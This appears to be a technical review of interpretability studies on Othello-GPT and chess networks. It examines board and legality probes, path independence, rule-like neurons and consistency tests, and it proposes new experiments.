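The score of 0.00 exaggerates how differently the championship network treats two histories. With 40 moves left in the game, 30 continuations contain 1,200 moves to check. If each had an independent 99.5% chance of passing, only 0.2% of pairs would have no failures. A move also fails if its probability falls from 1.1% to 0.9%, because that crosses the 1% limit. The limit is a particular problem for a network trained on strong players' games, which may give low probabilities to legal moves that such players avoid. In random play, every legal move is equally likely.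 But the championship network also failed the test with replaced moves, which doesn't depend on the 1% limit.

Cao and colleagues conclude from these results that the championship network is probably memorising statistics of its training games. The cause could be the kind of games or their number. According to Karvonen, the human Othello data contained only 132,921 games, while the synthetic data contained many millions. Chess-GPT learned from about 120 times as many human games, so it may not fail in the same way.

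The Othello results also leave open what board probes would find. Vafa and colleagues describe the two networks as similar on earlier tests, including probes for the current board. Karvonen reports that linear probes and editing the activations had worked on the synthetic network but gave poor results on the one trained on human championship games. If Vafa and colleagues are right, the championship network's activations contain the board, but its predictions still depend on how the game reached that position.

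### Similar activations in a chess network

Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, and 99.9% of the moves it recommends are legal. They studied its activations directly to see whether they have the Markov property, which here means that they depend only on the current arrangement of the pieces and not on the moves that led to it.

They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended with the same pieces on the same squares, and kept groups of at least ten. Within each group, they computed the cosine similarity between the activations at the end of different sequences and compared it with the average cosine similarity between activations in general.

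Activations for the same board were more similar than average at every layer. Their cosine was 0.24 above the general average after the first layer and 0.70 above it after the last, where the difference was 7.6 times the standard deviation of the cosines between random pairs. Davis and colleagues conclude that the activations are "path independent".

This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that two histories of the same board produce more similar activations than two unrelated games do. Histories of the same board often contain the same moves in a different order, and boards that appear ten times are likely to come from well-known openings. A network that recorded which moves had occurred, without working out the board, could also produce higher cosine similarities within groups.

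The first row of their results supports this objection. Before the first layer, the activations contain only the latest input symbol and its place in the sequence, so they can't represent a board. The cosine similarity within groups was still 0.04 above average, a statistically significant difference. The steep increase in later layers is better evidence that the network gives similar activations to different move sequences that reach the same board. A stricter comparison would use pairs of games that have the same length and last move but end with one piece on a different square.

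Full path independence may not be desirable in a network trained on human games. Karvonen found that a linear probe on Chess-GPT could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy. Two games can reach the same position, one through strong moves and the other through weak ones. A network that predicts the players' next moves should use that difference, so its activations and predictions should differ between the two games.

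### Whether the results conflict

The results of Vafa and colleagues and of Davis and colleagues are compatible. The networks played different games and learned from very different amounts of data, and the tests set different standards. A pair of Othello histories fails if one move falls below a probability limit, while the chess activations only have to be more similar than average. A single network could pass the chess test and fail the Othello test if a small difference between otherwise similar activations pushed one legal move below the limit.

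Running both tests on the same network would show whether this happens. As a third test, we propose collecting pairs of games that end with the same pieces on the same squares and the same side to move, running the 64 probes after each game, and counting the pairs whose decoded boards differ. The decoded boards in each pair should match because the pieces are the same, whatever the histories imply about the players.

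This count should be reported with whole-board accuracy, because the probes can decode the same wrong board from two different move histories. If each decoded board is correct 60% of the time and errors are independent between games, both boards are correct in 36% of pairs. Most of the other pairs would disagree, since two independent errors rarely produce the same board. A much lower rate of disagreement would mean that the probes' errors depend mainly on the position rather than on the moves that led to it.

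A network could handle 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 and 1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5 by recording the moves and ignoring their order. The two knight routes to b5 and b4 are a better test because they reach the same position through different moves. A researcher could also search for difficult histories instead of sampling them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) does this in chess, using an adversary that builds legal games designed to make a network predict illegal moves. A similar search could look for legal games after which the probes describe an impossible board.

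## Legal moves and kinds of rule violation in Othello-GPT

The board that probes decode from Othello-GPT's activations determines which moves are legal, so a researcher can compare those moves with the predictions of a separate legality probe. Cao and colleagues trained a legality probe, and another that sorts illegal moves by the rule they break. Both predict their labels well above chance. But two kinds of illegal move that overlap are labeled as mutually exclusive, so the probes can't show whether the implication between them holds in the network.

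### How the study compared legal and illegal moves

Cao and colleagues read the network's 512 activations after layer 5, the sixth of eight layers (numbering starts at 0). Linear board probes classify 99.4% of squares correctly there and are barely more accurate in the two layers above. The network rarely breaks the rules. Of 1,000 games it generated by sampling from its own predictions, 885 were legal from start to finish.

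At each position, a program sorts the 60 playable squares (all but the four in the centre) into legal moves and three kinds of illegal move:

- An occupied-square move places a disc where there already is one.
- A non-flanking move goes to an empty square and flanks nothing for either player.
- A wrong-turn move goes to an empty square and flanks only for the player whose turn it isn't.

The researchers took positions from 800 games of random legal play. For each position, they built one sequence ending in the move actually played and, for each kind of illegal move available, another ending in a random move of that kind. These sequences differ only in the last move, so the earlier moves alone can't distinguish the legal sequence from the illegal ones. The probes read the activations at that last move, after the network has received it.

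One probe distinguishes legal from illegal moves. On held-out games with equal numbers of each, it was right 89.0% of the time. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a random legal one, was 0.94. A second probe chooses between "legal" and the three kinds of illegal move. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares, where its F1 score was 0.64, compared with an average of 0.77.

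That weak spot is surprising because a program could detect the violation without working out the board. The centre squares are never candidates, so any occupied playable square must already appear in the list of moves, and the program would only have to check for a repeated square. The most likely explanation is that Othello-GPT never received an illegal move in training. Like the chess network that evaluates only legal moves, it did not need to represent why a move was illegal.

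The study also lacks a baseline for how well the last move's square and move number predict legality on their own. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that corner and edge moves are rarely legal early in a game and more often legal later, so a classifier given only the square and move number could beat guessing. Cao and colleagues checked that their probe couldn't separate two legal moves from the same game (AUROC 0.49), but this doesn't measure how well those two facts predict legality. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing every probe with such a "floor", the score achievable from simple facts about the input.

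### A detector that needs no labelled violations

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves from the distance between the activations at consecutive moves. They standardised this distance, or step length, against legal games at the same move number. Steps tend to be shorter than usual after an illegal move, so the detector compares the four steps starting at the suspect move with the four before it.

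The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for non-flanking moves and 0.60 for occupied squares. Measuring the steps between the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with the best of eight autoencoders. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the study picked the best autoencoder on the same 500 games that produced its score. At the threshold chosen for the original activations, the detector also flagged 37% of legal moves. It can't distinguish the kinds of violation, so it provides no evidence about how they are related.

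### Why the probe directions point away from each other

The second probe has a list of weights for each of its four classes. Cao and colleagues subtracted the average of the four lists from each list and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction for each class. The direction for "illegal" comes from the first probe. The cosine between "legal" and "illegal" is −0.83, and the directions for the three kinds of illegal move all have negative cosines with each other.

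The study explains this by saying that a move can't belong to more than one class. That is true of moves to occupied squares, since the other two classes contain only moves to empty squares. But the study also describes wrong-turn moves as a subclass of non-flanking moves, which is correct under the rules. The labelling program still gives each move only one label, so wrong-turn moves serve as negative examples of non-flanking moves.

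Subtracting the average also produces negative cosines. The four resulting lists, v₁ to v₄, add up to zero, so

(sum of the four squared lengths) + 2 × (sum of the six dot products) = 0

The dot products must therefore add up to a negative number. If the four lists have the same length, the six cosines average −1/3. If the original lists were orthogonal and equally long, every pair would have a cosine of exactly −1/3, so a negative cosine is no evidence that the network represents two classes as opposites.

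The −0.83 is negative because of the method too. Subtracting the average of all four classes' weights from the "legal" weights gives three quarters of the difference between the "legal" weights and the average weights of the three illegal classes. This direction points from illegal towards legal, while the first probe's "illegal" direction points the other way. The figure does show that the two probes, which the researchers fitted separately, found similar boundaries.

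A simplified network with two activations illustrates the effect of the labels. Suppose it responds to moves to empty squares as follows:

| Move | Activations (x, y) | Single label | Fails to flank for the mover? | Wrong turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | (0, 0) | Legal | No | No |
| Flanks for neither player | (1, 0) | Non-flanking | Yes | No |
| Flanks only for the opponent | (1, 1) | Wrong turn | Yes | Yes |

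If each probe uses the boundary with the widest margin between its positive and negative examples, the wrong-turn probe has direction (0, 1) with either set of labels. With overlapping labels, the non-flanking probe has direction (1, 0), so the cosine between the two probes' directions is 0. With single labels, the non-flanking probe must output yes at (1, 0) and no at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its direction becomes (1, −1), and the cosine drops to −0.71.

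The network is the same in both cases, and x is 1 for every wrong-turn move, as the rules require. The opposition comes entirely from making the non-flanking probe output no on moves that don't flank.

### Testing the inclusion with overlapping labels

The four-way probe can't test whether "wrong turn" implies "fails to flank", because it outputs only one class per move. If a researcher took its "non-flanking" output to mean "fails to flank", every wrong-turn output would count as a violation, and the conditional violation rate would be 100%. If the researcher instead added the wrong-turn and non-flanking probabilities to get the probability of "fails to flank", the rate would be 0%, because a sum of probabilities is never smaller than one of its parts. Both rates would be the same regardless of the probe's accuracy or what the network had learned.

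A proper test needs separate yes-or-no probes and labels that can be true together:

- "Empty" means that the square held no disc before the move.
- "Flanks" means that an unbroken row of the opponent's discs leads from the square to one of the mover's own.
- "Legal" means that the square was empty and the move flanks.
- "Wrong turn" means that the square was empty and the move flanks for the opponent but not for the mover.

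The definition of "flanks" ignores whether the square is empty, because otherwise "flanks" and "legal" would be the same label. The words "before the move" matter because these probes, like those in the study, read the activations after the move. By then the square always holds a disc, and an ordinary board probe would correctly output that it is occupied.

The researcher would train each probe on all kinds of move and count a violation whenever the wrong-turn probe and the flanking probe both output yes. The researcher would then compute the conditional rate and its baseline the same way as for pawn checks.

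The published probes allow a simpler check. A move that breaks the rules in any of the three ways is illegal, but the two probes have separate weights, so their outputs can contradict each other. A researcher could run both on the same held-out moves and count how often the four-way probe outputs a kind of violation while the other outputs "legal". The study doesn't report this count.

Passes complicate the turn rule. After White passes, a move that flanks only for Black is legal even though White was due to move, and the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. Cao and colleagues leave out these positions, where the network is most likely to make a mistake. Garg found that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of those directly after a pass.

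*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) reports more than 99% accuracy for a linear probe trained to detect whose turn it is in a similar network. In any game without a pass, the turn can be determined from whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, so the probe could reach that score and still make many errors after passes. Researchers should report accuracy on positions after a pass separately.

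### Comparing the decoded board, the legality probe and the network's moves

Othello-GPT is usually thought to work out the board state first and then use it to find the legal moves. The test proposed below would help locate an error in this process. It involves three comparisons, and no published study appears to make all of them.

Take the position after Black opens with C4. Black has discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5, and White has one on E5. It is White's turn, and the 60 playable squares divide as follows:

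| Kind of move for White | Squares |
|---|---|
| Legal | C3, C5, E3 |
| Occupied square | C4 |
| Wrong turn | E6, F5, F6 |
| Flanks for neither player | The other 53 |

The researcher would run the network once on this game and draw up three lists of moves:

1. Probes for the 64 squares decode the board, and a program works out White's legal moves on it.
2. A legality probe for each playable square predicts whether White can play there.
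3. The network's output gives the moves it favours. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, count a prediction as accurate if the K highest-scoring moves are all legal, where K is the number of legal moves. Here K is 3.

Unlike these legality probes, the one in the study reads the activations after a candidate move and would need a separate run for each square. Reading everything before White moves keeps the three lists comparable. The probes should also read a middle layer, because the network's output is nearly a linear function of its last layer, and a legality probe there would largely duplicate the third list.

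Suppose the square probes wrongly classify D5 as white. White's legal moves on the decoded board are then B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3. This one error adds three moves that are illegal on the true board, including D3, and removes a legal one, C5. The next table shows what different results for D3 would suggest.

| D3 legal on the decoded board? | Legality probe for D3 | D3 among the network's top three? | Most likely source of the error |
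|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The network has the board wrong and uses it |
| Yes | No | No | The square probes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Both kinds of probe, or a mistake that later layers correct |
| Yes | No | Yes | The network's board, and a legality probe that misses its effect |
| No | Yes | Yes | The network's step from the board to the legal moves |
| No | Yes | No | The legality probe |
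| No | No | Yes | The layers after the one that the probes read |

A legal move must be to an empty square, so the probes break this rule if the legality probe for C4 outputs yes and the square probe detects a disc there. A legal move must also flank at least one opposing disc. With White to move, the probes break this rule if the legality probe for D3 outputs yes but the decoded board has no straight line of black discs running from D3 to a white disc.

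The researcher should count violations of the two implications separately because checking them requires different information. Which squares are empty depends only on where the players have moved, while flanking depends on the colour of every disc in the row, and therefore on all the earlier flips. A network that recorded moves without computing flips could perfectly satisfy the implication that a legal square is empty and still violate the one about flanking.

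Violations of the second implication might cluster on squares like D3, which touches three black discs. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* found that, among illegal moves, the network tends to give higher scores to empty squares next to a disc. The post suggests that the network may check whether a square has an occupied neighbour, which is necessary for a legal move but not sufficient. If the legality probes depended on the same cue, they would often output yes for squares next to a disc even when a move there would flank nothing.

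### Checks on the three-way comparison

The comparison works only if the square probes detect flips, and there is good evidence that they do. Garg trained classifiers on where and when each player had placed discs, without information about flips, and they got at most 81% of squares right. Linear probes that label discs as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent reached 98.6%. Probes that label discs as black or white reached only 74.5%, below the corresponding baseline of 80%, so they would be a poor choice.

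To test flips directly, Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions where the move played flips exactly one disc and compared that move with another legal move that leaves the disc alone. The gap between the board probe's scores for the disc's two possible owners changed by about 14 from one move to the other, a more than millionfold change in the odds.

Because the labels are relative to the player to move, a single error in the network about whose turn it is may switch the owner of every disc on the decoded board. The program will then list E6, F5 and F6 as legal. Adding Baldwin's turn probe would help distinguish this error from many separate errors about discs.

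Like the chess probes trained on balanced data, the legality probes need adjusted thresholds. If they were 89% accurate on both legal and illegal moves, then in the example position they would output yes for an average of 2.7 of the 3 legal moves, but also for 6.3 of the 57 illegal ones.

The decoded board may be wrong even when the lists agree. For example, if the square probes miss the disc on C4, White's legal moves are still C3, C5 and E3. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reported that when networks retrained to output the Othello board got it wrong, the legal moves on their board often still matched those on the true board. Tests that compare moves should therefore also report whole-board accuracy.

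Researchers can test the explanations in the table by editing the activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shifted activations along the square probes' directions, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. If all three lists wrongly include D3, a researcher could change D5 from white to black in this way and check whether D3 disappears from the network's top moves.

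Such edits can change more than the researcher intends. In one of Baldwin's examples, changing the disc on A1 from white to black also changed B2 on the decoded board, because the two directions overlapped. The network then gave B4 a low probability. This was consistent with the decoded board, but B4 was still legal on the board Baldwin had intended. Decoding the whole board again after each edit would reveal such unintended changes.

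*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* made part of the three-way comparison in chess, without a legality probe. It used an adversary that chose legal moves to make the square probes as inaccurate as possible. When a network responded with an illegal move, the researchers checked whether that move was legal on the board decoded by the probes. For networks trained only to predict the next move, 39% of illegal moves were legal on the decoded board after training on 500,000 random games, 14% after 10 million random games and 19% after 16 million human games. These figures follow the table's caption. The study's text describes them as the share of illegal moves that were also illegal on the decoded board, but only the caption fits the study's conclusion that the probes were closer to the truth than the networks' moves.

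On that reading, about four in five illegal moves by the network trained on human games were also illegal on the decoded board, so errors in the decoded board can't explain those moves. The study concludes that the decoded board has little causal influence on the move. But its probes read the last layer, where the network has almost finished computing its prediction. In Othello-GPT, Baldwin replaced the whole decoded board at different layers and got the cleanest results at layers 4 and 5, although the board probes were most accurate at layer 6. The chess networks may also use the board in earlier layers. Repeating the comparison with probes in those layers could test this.

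## Shared structure and separate rules inside Othello-GPT

Comparing Othello-GPT's decoded board with its legality probes and its moves can show where the three conflict, but not why they agree elsewhere. Researchers have found evidence for two possible explanations. The first is shared structure, in which the network codes every disc on every square in the same way and all its later steps use that one board. The second is that the network contains hundreds of separate rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is nearly always right.

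### A board code made from squares and colours

The usual board probes have 192 weight vectors, one for each of three labels ("empty", "disc of the player to move" and "disc of the opponent") on each of 64 squares. Because researchers fit the probe for each square separately, they can't tell from the weights whether the network's representations of white discs on D4 and D5 have anything in common.

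In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) instead fitted one probe for the whole board. The probe gives a vector (a short list of numbers) to each square and to each of the three labels, which they call colours. Its design follows a scheme for storing symbols in neural networks that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990.

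A toy board with two squares, a and b, shows how the parts combine. The vectors are:

- square a: (1, 0)
- square b: (0, 1)
- player to move: (1, 1)
- opponent: (1, −1)
- empty: (−1, 0)

The first number in a colour vector separates occupied squares from empty ones, and the second separates the two players. Lee and colleagues found colour vectors with the same layout.

Suppose square a holds a disc of the player to move and square b is empty. Each square is stored as a 2 × 2 grid, made by multiplying each number in its square vector by each number in its colour vector. The grid for square a has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the grid for square b has rows (0, 0) and (−1, 0). The sum of the two grids is the binding matrix B, with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0).

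To read a square s, compute a score for each colour c:

score(s, c) = r_s · (B f_c)

where r_s is the square vector and f_c the colour vector. For square a, this picks out the first row of B and compares it with each colour:

| Square | Player to move | Opponent | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| b | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The highest score in each row is the right answer. Reversing the signs in the second column of B would switch the owner of every disc but leave empty squares empty. A mistake about whose turn it is might have the same effect.

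The trained probe builds B from the network's 512 activations, not from the true board. Each number in B is a weighted sum of those activations, and training adjusts the weights and all the vectors together until the scores match the labels.

### How well the parts reproduce the ordinary probes

Because every score is still a weighted sum of activations, the parts can be multiplied out to give an ordinary linear probe for each square and colour. If M_k is the grid of weights that connects activation k to B, the weight on that activation is

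r_s · (M_k f_c)

Lee and colleagues compared these weights with those of linear probes they had trained separately. With 64 numbers per square vector, the two sets of weights matched almost perfectly. But 64 numbers are enough to give every square its own independent entry, so this version can store the ordinary probes in a different format without sharing anything between squares. With 56 numbers, which are too few for independent entries, the weights were still very similar.

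The main version uses 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each colour. It classified about 99% of squares correctly from layer 7 of the network's 8 layers. The linear probes were about as accurate, but they used 98,304 parameters, while this version used 56,582.

Squeezing the squares together can produce wrong readings. Suppose the toy board has a third square, c, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), and it holds an opponent's disc. The rows of B are then (1.6, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.8). Squares a and c still read correctly, but b now scores 0.6 for "opponent" and 0.2 for "empty", which is wrong. Whatever B contains, every score for c equals 0.6 times the score for a plus 0.8 times the score for b.

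The same kind of relation holds in the real probe, which has 64 square vectors of only 52 numbers each, so the scores of at least 12 squares can be computed from those of the others. These relations come from the probe's design, not from the rules of Othello, and would hold even on activations from an untrained network. A researcher who wants to count violations should therefore still use separately fitted probes.

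Lee and colleagues tested whether the compression merely reflects a smaller number of directions in the linear probes. They reduced those probes with truncated SVD, which keeps the directions that best reproduce the weights. With as many parameters as the square-and-colour probe, the reduced probes were 85% accurate, and they needed 50% more parameters to reach 99%. At equal parameter counts, however, the reduced probes had 80 directions and the square-and-colour probe had 52 × 2 = 104, so part of the gap may come from the missing 24. The square-and-colour probe had also been trained for accuracy, while truncated SVD only approximates the original probes' weights.

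In a further control, Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with an artificial code that gave each square–colour pair its own random vector, with no relation between squares. The square-and-colour probe was 99% accurate on that code too, so high accuracy can't establish that the network's squares share a code.

The square vectors are better evidence. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to squares that touch that square on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial code. So the network's activations add some board geometry beyond what the probe and typical Othello positions produce.

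Lee and colleagues also edited the activations to change one or more discs, and the network's predicted moves then matched the edited board almost perfectly. Edits along the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, so this result doesn't favour the shared code over those directions. Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT computes with tensor products or keeps squares and colours in separate parts of its activations.

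A shared code for discs also doesn't show how the network detects flanking. The network still has to determine which rows of discs make a move legal, and it could do this with one general procedure or with a separate detector for every row.

### Neurons that detect particular rows

The evidence for separate detectors comes from a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. The post counts 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal by flanking, and tests on 60,000 positions whether individual neurons, the units inside each layer, respond to them.

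Most patterns that make a move legal have a corresponding neuron. In layers 4 to 6 (numbering from 0), neurons tied to a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Counting all neurons with a score above 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%. One neuron usually covers several patterns that make the same move legal.

Coverage may be even better than these figures suggest. The total of 1,036 counts patterns for all 64 squares, including 76 for moves to the four centre squares, which are never empty. About 97 patterns lack a neuron with a score above 0.9, but up to 76 of those can't occur in a game, so between about 21 and 97 possible patterns are left uncovered.

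Other neurons help compute the board state. When a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in layer 1 shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The neuron doesn't check the colours of the pieces, so it sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the result. The post also describes "clock neurons" that respond mainly to the move number, which is a useful cue for corner and edge moves.

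Singh and colleagues automated the search in November 2025. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that used at most four yes-or-no questions in a row to predict the neuron's activation from the board, the last move and the discs that had just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Rule-like neurons were most common in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes legal moves.

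Replacing these neurons with the outputs of their trees kept the network's legal-move accuracy high, while fixing them at their average values made accuracy drop sharply. The trees therefore capture much of what the neurons contribute.

In a finer experiment, Singh and colleagues switched off only the neurons whose trees matched one pattern for one square. They then compared positions where that pattern made a move to the square legal with positions where a different pattern did.

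| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Different pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |

Leaving out the 12 squares around the centre raised the last ratio from about 4 to about 10, which suggests that neurons near the centre serve more than one pattern. But even with the matching pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in 71% of cases, so the network must have other ways to recognise the same legal move.

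The trees are also too shallow for many patterns. A move that flanks n discs involves n + 2 squares: one empty, n holding the opponent's discs and one holding the mover's own. Four questions are enough for one or two flanked discs, but 428 of the 960 patterns that can occur have three or more. A poor fit for one of these could mean that the network has no separate rule for it, or only that the tree couldn't express the rule.

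The evidence is weaker for flips. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), Jim Maar tested a set of flipping rules, each defined by a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end. For each move, Maar switched off every neuron in the layer except those that matched the rules that applied. If the network flipped discs by these rules, the remaining neurons should have been enough. Keeping them worked no better than switching off all the neurons, except in later layers, where many neurons stayed on. Maar calls this mild evidence against the local-rules account and warns that the test covered one set of rules and may contain a bug.

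Maar also found that attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier moves, roughly copies each disc's previous colour and gives extra weight to moves on which the disc flipped. An approximation of this process matched the colours decoded after the real attention layers 82% of the time. This process looks less like a set of separate rules, although different attention heads handle different regions of the board.

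There is also evidence that the rules use a common board. Singh and colleagues removed the two directions that a square's probe uses and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, and they take this to mean that the network holds no second copy of the board. But 33% is suspiciously low, because always choosing the most common of the three labels scores at least that and usually more. The move number alone is also a good guide to whether a corner is still empty. The experiment needs repeating before the result is relied on.

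### Several sets of rules in one network

If a network learns two versions of Othello, it could keep a separate board for each or use one board for both. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants:

- **NoMidFlip** flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked row.
- **DelFlank** removes flanked discs instead of flipping them, and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs.
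- **Iago** has the same rules as Othello but scrambles the symbols that stand for the squares.

The board probes for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip pointed in very similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. The cosine between the ordinary Othello and DelFlank probes was lower, at about 0.67, but editing a DelFlank board with the ordinary Othello probes still worked nearly as well as using DelFlank's own. The network therefore seems to represent the board in much the same way for games with different rules.

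In Iago, by contrast, the structure is closer to two copies of the board than to one shared copy, although Chawla and colleagues also describe it as shared. The cosine similarity between the two sets of directions was 0.03, no higher than for random directions. Rotating one set to fit the other raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The two boards therefore have the same arrangement but lie in different directions. Two separately trained networks might also match after a rotation.

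NoMidFlip leaves the middle discs of a flanked line unflipped, so it differs from ordinary Othello only when a move flanks three or more discs in a line. After such a move, the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games. Chawla and colleagues found that the network's directions for a square differed between the games in proportion to how often its contents differed. In the last layer, this explained 95% of the variation.

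They traced the choice between the games to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5, counting from 1. Without them, the network still gave 96.4% of its probability to legal moves, down from 99.9%. The probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. If both figures come from the same positions, about two thirds of the lost probability went to moves that neither game allows, so the components do more than choose between rule sets.

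Chawla and colleagues warn that finding that a network treats two rule systems alike where they agree reveals little about the parts that handle the rare inputs where they conflict. For example, some games are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, but only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in both at move 10. On longer games legal in both, the DelFlank probes in layer 5 were 67% accurate, while the ordinary Othello probes were about 99% accurate. Sharing a board code across the two games didn't keep the DelFlank board accurate on positions that were very rare in training.

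### Where the two accounts predict different violations

The two accounts are partly compatible, since hundreds of local rules could write to and read from a single shared representation of the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives Othello-GPT as an example of a network that may combine a model of the board with brittle heuristics. The accounts differ on how the network gets from the board to the legal moves, which might involve one procedure for every row or a separate detector for each.

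Shared structure can be hard to distinguish from separate rules. One reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If all the checks ran at once, an observer might mistake one algorithm for hundreds of unrelated rules. Another reader argues that a transformer couldn't have a single component that works out all the flips in a game. To decide which discs a move flips, the component would need its own results for the previous moves, and the network has only eight layers for up to 60 moves, so one would expect this design to produce local rules.

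Consistency depends on whether the rules cover every case equally well. On ordinary positions, both accounts predict almost the same results. Suppose 100 of 100,000 legal moves depend on a row that has no good detector, and the network misses half of them. That adds 50 errors, or 0.05%, which would be hard to distinguish from the legality probes' own errors. In a sample of only those 100 moves, the error rate would be 50%.

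Three kinds of position could separate the accounts:

- **Moves that are legal because of a single rare row.** If the detectors are separate, the square probes should decode the row correctly while the legality probe outputs no. With one general procedure, this should happen no more often for rare rows than for common ones.
- **Rows that only partly match a rule.** The A4 rule checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but ignores their colours. It predicts that the early layers will sometimes represent discs as flipped when the move hasn't enclosed them, and that the error will disappear in later layers.
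- **Positions that are unusual for their move number.** If clock neurons matter, the network should be more likely to miss a legal corner move early in the game than the same move, made legal by the same row, late in the game.

Long rows are natural candidates for the first test, but they are harder to decode because the probes must get more squares right. If the probes decode each square correctly 99.4% of the time and errors are independent, they decode all three squares of the shortest row correctly 98.2% of the time and all eight squares of the longest row 95.3% of the time. Long rows will therefore cause more mistakes under either account. The test should include only positions where the probes decode every square of the row correctly, and compare long and short rows at similar move numbers.

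A row that seems rare may still appear often in training. Othello-GPT's 20 million games contain up to 1.2 billion moves, so if a row were the only reason for one move in 100,000, the games would still include about 12,000 examples. The championship network that Vafa and colleagues tested would be a better subject because it learned from far fewer games, which would include only about 80 examples at the same rate.

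No published study appears to have run these tests. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested checking whether the network's illegal predictions come from rare cases that its rules handle badly, but such errors are hard to collect. The post cites an error rate of 0.01%, so finding 100 errors would take about a million positions. Maar measured a rate of 0.007% on 1,024 games, or about four errors.

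A search would be quicker than random sampling. The nearest example is in chess, where *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* classified the illegal moves that its adversary provoked. Moving a piece that had no legal move was always among the most common errors. The paper didn't sort the errors by how rare the position was, and it notes that its search finds whichever errors are easiest to cause. For Othello, a program could instead build a separate set of legal games for each of the 960 patterns, with each game ending in a move that depends on one chosen row. Plotting each pattern's violation rate against its frequency in training would show whether the network handles rare rows worse than common ones.

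## What high and low consistency scores can show about unified understanding

A network has a unified understanding of a game if its concepts rest on shared internal structure, so that what it represents about one concept constrains what it represents about the others. A consistency score measures only how often the outputs of separate probes contradict each other. A network could therefore score high by having an accurate but unconnected detector for every concept, while faulty probes could produce a low score even if the network had one well-connected representation.

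### What researchers measured in each case

| Network and its input | Concepts | Relation tested or testable | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, board | 209 properties of positions | 20 implications and 28 exclusions | Accuracy of each probe, by layer and stage of training | Contradictions between probes |
| Maia-2, board | 172 properties of positions | One implication and 80 exclusions | Accuracy of each probe, by rating setting | Contradictions between probes |
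| Chess transformer without search, board and move | Absolute pin, alignment of king and slider | A pin implies alignment, and a pinned piece can't leave its line | Accuracy of the pin probe, angle between directions, effects of patching | Violations of either rule |
| Chess-GPT, moves | Contents of each square | The 64 outputs describe a possible board | Accuracy per square | Share of decoded boards that are impossible |
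| Othello-GPT, moves | Legal moves and three kinds of illegal move | A wrong-turn move fails to flank | Accuracy of the probes, angles between directions | Violations with overlapping labels |
| Othello-GPT, moves | Contents of each square | A legal move flanks a disc on the decoded board | Accuracy of a shared board code, effects of edits | Agreement between the board, legality probes and predicted moves |
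| Othello-GPT, championship or random games | Legal continuations | Histories that reach the same board allow the same continuations | Failures across pairs of histories | Whether the decoded boards also differ |
| Leela Chess Zero, board | Evaluation of the position | Equivalent positions have equal evaluations | How often evaluations differ | Contradictions between internal concepts |

Researchers counted contradictions only in the last two cases, and in both they looked at the networks' outputs. The tests on probes are still missing, and the Leela results show why a low consistency score would be hard to interpret.

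### A superhuman engine with inconsistent evaluations

Fluri and colleagues checked whether Leela's evaluation changes after its recommended move. They also compared its evaluations of three other kinds of paired positions that should have the same value. If a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result. On a board without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the position doesn't change its value. If White and Black swap positions and the turn to move also switches, the evaluation for the player to move should stay the same.

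The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount on Leela's scale from −1 to 1.

| Change to the position | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
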